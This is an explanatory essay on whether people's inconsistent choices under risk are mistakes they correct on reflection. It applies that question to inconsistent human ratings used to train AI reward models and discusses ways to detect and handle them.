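When two versions of a question lead the same person to different answers, a value-learning system has to decide which answer to use. The most direct way is to show the person both answers and ask. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, described reversing a choice of his own that broke one of his rules, and wrote, "I have corrected an error." If most people react as Savage did, designers can present them with constructed alternatives, point out the conflicts and build a utility function from the corrected answers. If many people stand by their conflicting choices, a coherent utility function will contradict some of those choices.

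A reconsidered choice is one that a person confirms or changes after seeing that it conflicts with other choices or with a stated rule. Correcting a violation of a rule suggests that it was a mistake, while knowingly keeping it suggests that it was intentional. This distinction is hard to apply because people may keep a conflict out of boredom or correct one out of politeness.

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make some choices, read arguments for and against five rules of decision theory, and discuss the rules with him for about half an hour before deciding whether to revise anything. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball report in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) that most of the executives' choices followed the rules either from the start or after the discussion. But an expert can easily give away which answer is supposed to be right in half an hour of conversation.

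In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people prepared arguments instead of a conversation. Few participants changed their choices after learning that they had violated independence, as Nielsen and Rehbeck note in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing in the Allais paradox and in a problem about bets with unknown odds. They found the argument against independence more convincing in both problems, yet most of them chose in line with independence in the Allais problem.

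### Two answers side by side

Benjamin and colleagues wanted people to notice a conflict between their choices without being taught the rule behind it. Earlier researchers had described a medical choice in terms of both lives saved and lives lost on the same page. They found that the share of people who took the risk fell between the shares who did so when shown only one description. But participants in those experiments had not first chosen under each description separately, so they had no conflict to resolve.

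In the new experiment, 596 Cornell students made imaginary investments for retirement, and 237 of them returned for another session two to four weeks later. All the choices came from one decision tree. At 35, the student takes either a safe investment or a risky one. The risky one leads, with equal chances, to a good or a bad position at 50, where the student again chooses between a safe and a risky investment. In one version, the safe investment at 35 pays $100,000 a year in retirement. In the good position, the student can have $150,000 for certain or a coin flip between $225,000 and $108,000. In the bad position, the choice is between $72,000 for certain and a coin flip between $108,000 and $52,000.

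The researchers presented these plans in seven formats. One format showed the plan of choosing the risky investment every time as two coin flips in a row. Another showed it as a single lottery with a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000, since two of the four routes end at $108,000. The prospects were the same, but the format affected how students compared this plan with one that played safe in the good position. The share choosing one of the two plans was 25% in the first format and 43% in the second.

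Each pair of neighbouring formats tested one simple condition. The researchers proved that the six conditions, together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, are equivalent to expected utility theory for decisions spread over time. They split independence into such small parts because untrained people find the whole condition hard to follow.

A student whose answers in two formats disagreed saw both answers and had to say whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student who thought the choices should match could change either one to match the other, keep both, or swap both. For a cycle, the program listed the options, and the student could rank them or tick a box to refuse. Students went through the conflicts and the cycles twice in each session. The experiment also included questions about a random quarter of the pairs that already agreed, to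 measure how often people change an answer merely because they are asked about it.

The students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of their inconsistent answers but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. They gave inconsistent answers in 22.4% of the possible cases at the start and 8.4% by the end of the second session. Intransitivities fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%.

The questions about consistent answers rule out that students simply changed whatever the program asked about. Students may still have felt pressure to please, because only those with a conflict read that they had chosen one option "but" had chosen the other elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues now think "and" would have been better. The options also had the same letters in different formats, which may have hinted that the answers should match.

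The fall in cycles is less impressive than it looks, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. Anyone who agreed to rank the options removed the cycle, whatever they thought of it, and the instructions were to put tied options in any order. Students agreed to rank in about 73% of cases. When they refused, the most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred. Only a fifth of the refusals, or about 32 of the 591 cycles, came from students who maintained that their preferences really were cyclic. Yet earlier in the experiment, more than half of the students had said they could imagine having cyclic preferences among three prizes.

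The improvement also faded. A student could have up to three cycles, one for each format that compared whole plans. The average fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but was back up to 0.8 when students made fresh choices weeks later, so they had corrected one set of answers without learning to avoid cycles.

Students didn't get better at meeting one condition, which requires their plans for age 50 to stay the same whether or not they are also making the earlier choice at 35. In one format, they decided only what to do at 50 in the good and bad positions. In another, they first chose between the safe and the risky investment at 35, then planned for the same two positions at 50. Their plans for 50 differed between the two formats in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end.

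Students who have just turned down a certain $100,000 may compare every later outcome with it. Benjamin and colleagues tested a theory of this kind, which predicts that people take more risk after giving up the safe option. But about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. These violations may well be intentional, but without a better explanation for them, a designer wouldn't know what to add to the description of the options.

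The students' reasons for revising matter for uncovering existing preferences. After 45.7% of revisions, they said they had made a mistake. After 38.4%, they said that all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the condition in question. But students who gave the second answer may have constructed a preference during the experiment, in which case their inconsistent answers did not misreport an existing one.

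If students were discovering settled preferences, their final answers in the two sessions should match more often than their first answers. The final answers matched 72.2% of the time, only slightly more than the first answers, which matched 68.1% of the time. Random choices would have matched about half the time. Most students saw different amounts of money in the second session, which could explain some of the changes, but more than a fifth of the final choices differed even for students who saw the same amounts.

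None of the formats produced the answers that students reached after reconsidering, so none could save the work of having people reconsider. Students also didn't tend to move towards the answers they had given in simpler formats. But reconsidering did reduce noise. In a statistical model that treats every departure from expected utility as an error, the variance of the errors fell by about 70% over the two sessions, with no detectable change in the students' average attitude to risk.

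### Handing the choice to a rule

Unlike Benjamin and colleagues, who never stated the rules their students had broken, Nielsen and Rehbeck began by asking people about the rules. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, could make a choice themselves or let a rule make it for them. Each rule appeared as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. Under the rule of transitivity, someone who picks A over B and B over C automatically gets A rather than C. Accepting or rejecting a rule could affect how much money participants took home, so they had a reason to accept only rules they wanted to follow.

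The researchers offered participants six standard rules, including transitivity, independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives, along with the opposite of each. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would give the same person C rather than A. On average, participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't just accepting every rule they saw.

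Participants then chose among lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Accepting a rule made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24% of the time. A machine could therefore infer little about people's choices from the principles they say they accept, or about their principles from their choices.

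Finally, each participant saw the accepted rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Out of 468 conflicts with the standard rules, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% and dropped the rule in 13%. In 37% they kept both. The average conceals large differences between rules:

| Rule accepted | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
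|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Its opposite | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Its opposite | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other change. Nobody who had accepted the opposite of transitivity revised their choices to form a cycle and satisfy it. But people revised their choices to fit the opposite of independence almost as often as they revised them to fit independence.

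Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested independence online with 500 people. This time 75% accepted the rule and 25% accepted its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with the rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit the rule 31% of the time, for both rules. At least in this sample, correcting a violation of independence may show only that people will follow whatever rule they have accepted.

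The online participants also took a test that rewards stopping to think instead of giving the obvious answer. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Those who scored above average were about as likely to drop the rule (30%) as to change their choices (27%). If violations of independence were mostly careless, one would expect more reflective people to side with the rule more often than others.

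The conflicts that people left alone are difficult to interpret. Some participants may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, which charged people a dollar for choosing without the rule, the figure rose much more clearly, from 33% to 65%. But keeping both the rule and the conflicting choice can also be reasonable, since someone may accept a rule in general and make an exception in a particular case, as people do with many other rules.

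### Which violations people correct

Nielsen and Rehbeck's main comparison pooled all six rules and counted each conflict as a separate piece of evidence, which gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to rules with many test questions. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine re-analysed the data to correct for this. Across all the rules, they still found that people corrected more violations of the standard rules than of their opposites. When they analysed each rule separately, the effect held only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

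For some rules, the failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. For example, only 5% of people had accepted the opposite of the consistency rule, which left almost nothing to compare. Bayle and colleagues also found no difference for independence, and that result is more convincing because the online experiment produced 471 conflicts with the rule and 216 with its opposite.

They also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, which tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. This confirms the original effect, although people left most violations uncorrected. In the first stage, 78% accepted the standard rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% must have accepted both, even though the two rules contradict each other. This gives some reason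 to doubt how carefully people considered them.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast between the rules. People may reject independence, or they may fail to see that they have broken it, since independence involves mixtures of lotteries and the other two rules don't. A machine should leave people's choices alone if they reject the rule, but explain it better and ask again if they don't understand it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's data don't show which explanation is right, because a person who rejects the rule and one who doesn't understand it may both leave their conflicting choices unchanged.

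The result for transitivity also has a weakness. In two of the three sets of lotteries that tested it, one option had a clearly higher average payment and a smaller downside. Few people produced cycles with these lotteries, and those who did had probably not been paying attention, so they would correct the error when they saw it. Such corrections don't show how people would react to a cycle that had a reason behind it, such as the ones that Butler and Pogrebna's students repeated when asked the same questions again.

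### Violations that people keep

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries for which people could have such a reason. In this example, a single random draw decides what all three lotteries pay:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Q | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| R | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose Q over P, to avoid getting €5 when Q would have paid €14. They may also choose R over Q, to avoid getting €3 when R would have paid €9, and P over R, to avoid getting €9 when P would have paid €24. These choices form a cycle, but the person followed the same principle each time and may see nothing to correct.

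The experiment had 237 participants in Bonn, mostly students, and covered four rules, including transitivity and branch independence. Under branch independence, if two lotteries share a payoff that has the same probability in each, replacing it with a different shared payoff shouldn't change which lottery a person prefers. People violate this part of independence in the Allais paradox.

Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure in several ways. They left out the opposite rules, because an absurd rule might make the standard ones look better by comparison. They described each rule as a "choice assistant" rather than a decision rule. In the last stage, every participant could revise all the choices related to a rule, whether or not they had accepted or broken it.

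Acceptance was lower than in Ohio, at 68% rather than 83% for transitivity and 40% rather than 82% for branch independence. The researchers then classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and making choices that fitted it, and as intentional if the person ended up not accepting the rule and still breaking it. With four rules and 237 people, there were 948 cases. About 240 of them involved a violation that fitted one of these definitions, and about 70% of those violations were intentional.

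The share was 91% for branch independence (58 people against 6) and 73% for transitivity (30 against 11). The classification left out 26 of the 67 people who had at least one cycle. Some of them removed their cycles without accepting the rule, and others accepted the rule but kept a cycle.

The 70% figure depends heavily on how the researchers treated people who did nothing. Anyone who declined a rule at the start, broke it and then changed nothing counted as an intentional violator, and a violation counted as a mistake only if the person changed a choice. Only 29% of the intentional violations, or about 49 cases, came from people who first accepted the rule and later dropped it, which is fewer than the 73 mistakes. The other intentional violators had declined the rule from the start, and some of them may just have wanted to finish.

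People who decline a rule don't necessarily reject it, either. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little to gain by handing over the choice. People may also decline because they enjoy choosing for themselves.

Humphrey and Kruse returned to Slovic and Tversky's method in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), with far more people than the original 29 and with real money at stake. Their participants read arguments about the particular choice they faced. According to an earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024), participants systematically violated Savage's version of independence after reading the arguments but not before. A second study by Humphrey and Kruse in 2025 also found that violations persist.

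More information led to more violations, the opposite of what a defender of independence would expect. The arguments may have helped people notice a reason they already cared about, such as avoiding regret. Or they may have supplied that reason, just as MacCrimmon may have supplied the executives with a reason to follow independence.

### Why the experiments disagree

Benjamin and colleagues suspect that pressure to please the experimenter explains some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's results. A rule drawn as a neat diagram is attractive, and nothing on the screen suggests why anyone might want to break it. The opposite rules test whether people simply accept any rule they are shown, but don't give them a reason to break the original rules, since hardly anyone has a good reason to follow an absurd rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that people had chosen the rules themselves, so they were being held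 to their own advice rather than the experimenter's.

Researchers can reduce the pressure by letting people revise their choices without telling them that anything is wrong. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, who gave people 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of them. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement with expected utility, the average rose from 0.676 to 0.761, about a quarter of the distance to 1. People evidently make some corrections without prompting. The increase probably understates how many they would make, because participants couldn't revise every choice and might not have noticed all the conflicts.

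The results also depend on who is asked to revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, which left out everyone who had rejected the rule. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to below half for transitivity. The two studies answer different questions, so their findings don't conflict. Among people who want to follow a rule, many violations are mistakes, but people who don't want to follow it are the most likely to object when a machine enforces it.

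The display had an especially large effect on a rule called dominance, which forbids choosing a lottery when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. Here is one of the pairs from Bonn:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

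Adding up the columns shows that both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30. The first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance, so the first is worth 36 cents more on average. But the last column of the table gives people a vivid reason to choose the second. Of the participants who saw outcomes matched up like this, 52% broke the rule at least once. A separate group of 112 people saw each lottery as a list of amounts and probabilities, and none broke it.

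Violations of the other rules remained mostly intentional with the simple list, even though it hides what a person stands to miss. Among the clear cases in the group that saw the list, 83% of violations of transitivity and about 86% of violations of branch independence were intentional. The share of people with cycles also rose, from 28% to 45%. Visible regret therefore can't fully explain why people kept their cycles, although inertia would affect both displays equally.

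### What holds for transitivity and for independence

Most people accept transitivity as a general rule, and most did even in Bonn, where the researchers had removed several features that might have encouraged acceptance. Most people will also rank the options in a cycle if someone asks them to. The evidence that they regard the cycle as a mistake is much weaker. The cycles that people corrected in Ohio mostly had no good reason behind them, and the Cornell students could hardly rank the options without removing the cycle. In Bonn, where participants could change individual choices but nobody asked them for a ranking, more people kept their cycles and declined the rule than corrected their cycles and accepted it.

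A system that finds a cycle can therefore usually get a ranking by asking for one, but it should let the person refuse. Benjamin and colleagues think their results would justify imposing transitivity on people's choices. That seems reasonable when cycles come from inattention. When a person can explain the cycle, as someone choosing among P, Q and R could, the ranking may only show how they answer when the form requires one.

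The evidence for independence is weaker. People readily accept it as an abstract rule, at least when they are also offered its opposite. When it conflicts with a particular choice, they change the choice only about a third of the time, and in the online experiment they did so about as often when a choice conflicted with the opposite rule. The best result for independence comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck's single question on branch independence, where 12 of the 22 people who had accepted the rule and broken it changed their choices, whereas very few people did so in Bonn.

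The Cornell experiment looks like an exception, since most of the conditions that make up independence improved there. But the largest group of violations came from showing two coin flips as a single lottery. These fell from 26.1% of possible cases to 8.9%. People would understandably treat them as mistakes, because the two descriptions give the same chances of the same amounts and the only difficulty is the arithmetic. The only condition that did not improve involved passing up a guaranteed income, just as people pass up a guaranteed gain if they take the gamble in the Allais paradox.

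It seems likely that people reject their violations of independence when these come from miscalculating the odds, but often keep them when they come from caring about what they gave up. Designers can prevent many of the miscalculations by working out the final probabilities and showing them, but this won't remove violations that come from caring about what was given up. Asking again, first with the certain alternative shown and then without it, would at least show whether giving it up changes the person's choice.

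## Inconsistency in the human feedback used to train AI systems

Most people whose judgements train AI systems score or compare each item only once, so developers can't tell whether the same person would answer differently later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these answers don't express a preference at all, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers.

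Their evidence comes from two public datasets. One is PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers during conversations. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Both datasets contain scores, but reward models more often learn from choices between two answers, and someone who uses a scale carelessly can still choose consistently. The better-known datasets rarely show one person the same item twice, so they can't be used to check for inconsistency.

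### Different scores for similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between lists, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody saw the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within one person's scores.

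| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The median rate for PRISM looks oddly high compared with the overall rate of 20%. In a separate check with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs were inconsistent, so the median probably comes from that larger set. Many of its pairs may be different answers to the same prompt, which people should score differently if one is better. The smaller set has this problem too, since 135 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers.

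In 44 cases, the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical items received similar scores, so these cases don't show how common this inconsistency is.

The 36% inconsistency figure from PluriHarms includes some differences in scores that the researchers expected. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers judged the prompts in three of these pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they expected people to find one prompt more harmful, for instance because it asked what personal details a school records about its pupils while the other asked only about grades. In 106 of the cases counted as inconsistent, people scored that prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

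People also scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. For the three equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

### Whether the pairs are equivalent

The 17% varies a lot between the three pairs:

| Subject of both prompts | Mean scores | Scores more than 30 points apart |
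|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0, which is hard to defend, though the prompts do differ slightly. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. An annotator who knows little about reactors has to rely on the wording, and maximising power output may sound more like engineering. The averages differ by 15 points, so people seem to have shared this impression.

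One of the app prompts asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. For a different pair of prompts, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a good reason for a lower score. By that rule, the app prompts aren't equivalent either.

This is a general problem with PluriHarms because of how Li and colleagues built it. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 prompts, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and told it to stay on the same topic while varying the risk as much as possible. The final 150 prompts include at most two versions of any original, so two very similar prompts may well be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm.

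Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so we don't know how much a person's score varies when the wording stays the same. Without knowing that, we couldn't conclude that the wording changed people's scores, even if the prompts were perfectly equivalent. The app prompts had almost the same average score, although more than a fifth of annotators changed their score by over 30 points, so the changes must have gone in both directions. This looks more like noise, or like people reading the prompts in different ways, than a shared reaction to the wording.

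### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four kinds and propose a different way to detect and handle each.

| Response | What the annotator is doing | Proposed test | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without an opinion | Repeat the item later and see whether the score changes | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot | Reword the item and see whether the score changes | Improve the question |
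| Measurement artifact | Misreading the item or misusing the scale | Change the order of items and look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view | Check that it survives repetition and rewording, fits related answers and predicts behaviour | Use it for training |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time.

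The researchers classified 25 of the 44 PRISM cases as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello". They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be seen as either balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, such as when a person gave scores of 1 and 47 to a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's question. Only one case was classified as a genuine but unsettled preference.

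The proposed tests can't produce this classification, because every case had failed the same test, with the person scoring an identical item differently. The researchers separated the cases mainly by judging whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data. The earlier conversation may also have differed, since the researchers matched only the prompt, the answer and the chatbot.

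The distinction still matters for designers. Someone who wavers over Kanye West may have two relevant considerations in mind, and separate questions about balance and directness could bring out both. Better questions won't help someone who has no view about a greeting.

### Removing the less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on harm. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated the variance of each person's scores within a theme. They divided that variance by the average variance of random sets of the same size drawn from all of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores on a theme are no more alike than their scores in general.

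The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out. They report that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100.

Filtering appears to have a smaller effect than this. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11 prompts. The headline figure is probably the sum of the two, 28 prompts or about 18.7%. The 13-point gap is between the two halves, so removing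 the less consistent half would raise the mean by only about 6.6 points. Some close votes would also flip if the annotators were split at random, and the researchers don't report how many.

The ratio may not measure inconsistency, either. Suppose one annotator gives 5 to a question about background checks for gun buyers and 95 to a request for help with smuggling guns, while another gives both about 90 because they involve guns. The first annotator's ratio is higher because their scores vary more within the theme, but the two prompts deserve different scores. People who judge each request by its details might well be more permissive on average than people who object to whole topics. If so, removing annotators with high ratios would change whose values the system learns, even though the developers thought they were only removing noise.

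Screening people in advance wouldn't work in any case, because no demographic or psychological trait predicted the ratio well.

### Repeating the same moral question

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of equivalence by repeating the same questions. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from the 19 people in one study and 52 in another who completed at least half of the task.

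People hardly ever changed their minds when one patient had an obviously stronger claim. In the larger study, they gave their less common answer to the three controversial choices 12% to 14% of the time. The rate was 10% for the only choice in the smaller study that divided people as much as the researchers had intended. The abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18%.

These figures understate how often a single retest would produce a different answer. Someone who gives their less common answer 14% of the time will give different answers in about 24% of pairs of sessions (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). Only five of the 52 people answered all six choices the same way every time.

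Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the larger study, people saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. People changed their answers more often when a model of their priorities gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls are the most informative choices, because they show how a person weighs one feature against another. A developer who discarded every unstable answer would lose much of that information.

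Both samples were small, and the participants had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent, or they might be inconsistent about different cases.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person agreed 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed 73% of the time. This small gap doesn't establish that people disagree with themselves almost as much as with each other, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so should contain less error from small samples. Even when the researchers fitted models to individual sessions of choices made by a fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time.

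### Consistent annotators and cyclic majorities

The earlier example of three raters showed that people who are each consistent can still produce a cycle when their judgments are combined. Different readings of the instructions are enough to cause one. Suppose three annotators compare three answers to someone who has just lost a job. Answer A is a detailed guide to unemployment benefits, B is a sympathetic message with a short summary of the rules, and C is a friendly list of things to do this week. The instructions ask which answer is more helpful, and each annotator understands "helpful" differently.

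| What "helpful" means to the annotator | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Informative | A, B, C |
| Comforting | B, C, A |
| Practical | C, A, B |

If three annotators rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each ranking is transitive, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by two votes to one each time.

Repeating or rewording the questions wouldn't reveal the cause, because each annotator would give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether different groups interpret the same item differently. If the annotators only disagree about what "helpful" means, clearer instructions could remove the cycle. If they understand the instructions the same way but want different things, developers have to personalise the system or choose a rule for combining preferences.

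The votes alone don't show that three different people cast them. One person with a cyclic preference who answers wrongly a third of the time would produce the same two-to-one majorities on average. So would someone whose transitive ranking changes from day to day, like the academic adviser in Regenwetter and colleagues' example.

### What pairwise choices can't identify

Larger datasets don't solve this problem if each person contributes one anonymous choice between two answers. Here are three very different populations:

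| Population | Choices in every pair | Favourite of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A | 50:50 | Half A, half C |
| Half rank A, C, B and half rank B, C, A | 50:50 | Half A, half B |
| Everyone picks at random | 50:50 | A third each |

All three populations look the same in pairwise data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove the general point in the same way in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They match one type of person with another who has exactly opposite preferences, so the two types cancel out in every comparison, whatever those preferences are.

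Asking people for their favourite of three answers distinguishes the populations in the table. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. This requires very many people and enough variety in the answers. It also assumes that each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and developers may not know which features matter to people.

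An even split between two answers might come from two camps with firm views, from people who each waver, or from people who have no opinion and pick an answer because they must. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices aren't enough to distinguish these cases, and work out what additional data would be.

Repeated questions measure how much of the disagreement lasts. With two firm camps, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone picks at random, both rates are one half. Saravanan and colleagues define a measure of lasting disagreement, τ, which runs from 0 to 1, and show that

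(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person gives two different answers) = τ / 2

One of the kidney choices split people 53% to 47%, so two people would disagree about half the time. On average, people gave their less common answer about 14% of the time, so two answers from the same person would differ at most about 24% of the time. The difference between these two rates is at least 0.26, which makes τ at least about 0.5. Much of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady views.

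The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, the formula overstates lasting disagreement. Asking twice also can't distinguish people who waver from people with no opinion, since both may answer at random. Adding a "no opinion" option solves this if people use it honestly.

### Changes to data collection

*Position* includes a plan for adding consistency checks to ordinary annotation work. In the cheapest version, developers repeat 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They need about 15 to 20 repeats to estimate one person's consistency. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a cost of $5,000.

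A more expensive version also rewords 10% to 15% of the items and compares the scores of people who saw different wordings. This comparison can miss changes that cancel out across people. The two app prompts had nearly the same average score, so showing them to different people would probably have revealed little, even though many individuals gave the two prompts very different scores. Showing both wordings to the same people would reveal these changes, and exact repeats would show how many of them were noise.

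The rewording has to preserve the question's meaning, which can be difficult. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest "How dangerous is this prompt?" as another way to ask how harmful a prompt is, but an insult can be harmful without being dangerous.

An option to give no opinion is easy to add, but developers have to decide what to do when raters choose it. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties, so that developers can train on them. Judging two responses equally good is different from having no opinion, though, so it would be better to offer both options.

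Developers should also record which answers came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, a broad class of standard methods can't reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary. The researchers find that even minimal information of this kind can substantially improve training, and that a system can learn the best policy for the group as a whole if every type of user gives feedback on each item.

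There is less direct evidence that the other changes produce better models. Chidambaram and colleagues report better results from choices among three answers than between two. Some of that gain may come from the extra information in each choice, whether or not it helps to identify different types of people. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, where the task was to decide whether to average out a disagreement, personalise the system or ask people more questions. Forced choices alone did little better than guessing, and only combining repeats with a no-opinion option reliably led to the right decision in all three situations.

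Developers can also change how they fit the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that the standard method gives more influence to people whose choices are uncertain. Under their assumptions, a person's influence depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose one answer over the other. This is 0.24 for someone who chooses it 60% of the time and about 0.05 for someone who chooses it 95% of the time, so the less certain person counts roughly five times as much. In a test on simulated people based on real users, a different fitting method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method's theoretical guarantee requires preferences to be spread symmetrically around the average, so it doesn't cover populations where a small group has very strong views.

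Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model. In a fair test, two teams would get the same budget, and one would spend part of it on repeating and rewording questions. The test would then compare how well their models predict choices that people have had time to reconsider. Ordinary one-off ratings would be a poor test, because a model could predict them well by learning the effects of wording and order that the repeated and reworded questions are meant to remove.

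## Language models as stand-ins for human choosers

Language models make it possible to build and test the kind of human stand-in that Hibbard's and Armstrong's proposals need. A system could ask such a model to compare far more outcomes than any person would have the patience for, then fit a utility function to its answers. The result would be useful only if those answers match the choices people would make and don't contradict one another too often.

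### Choosing between two lives

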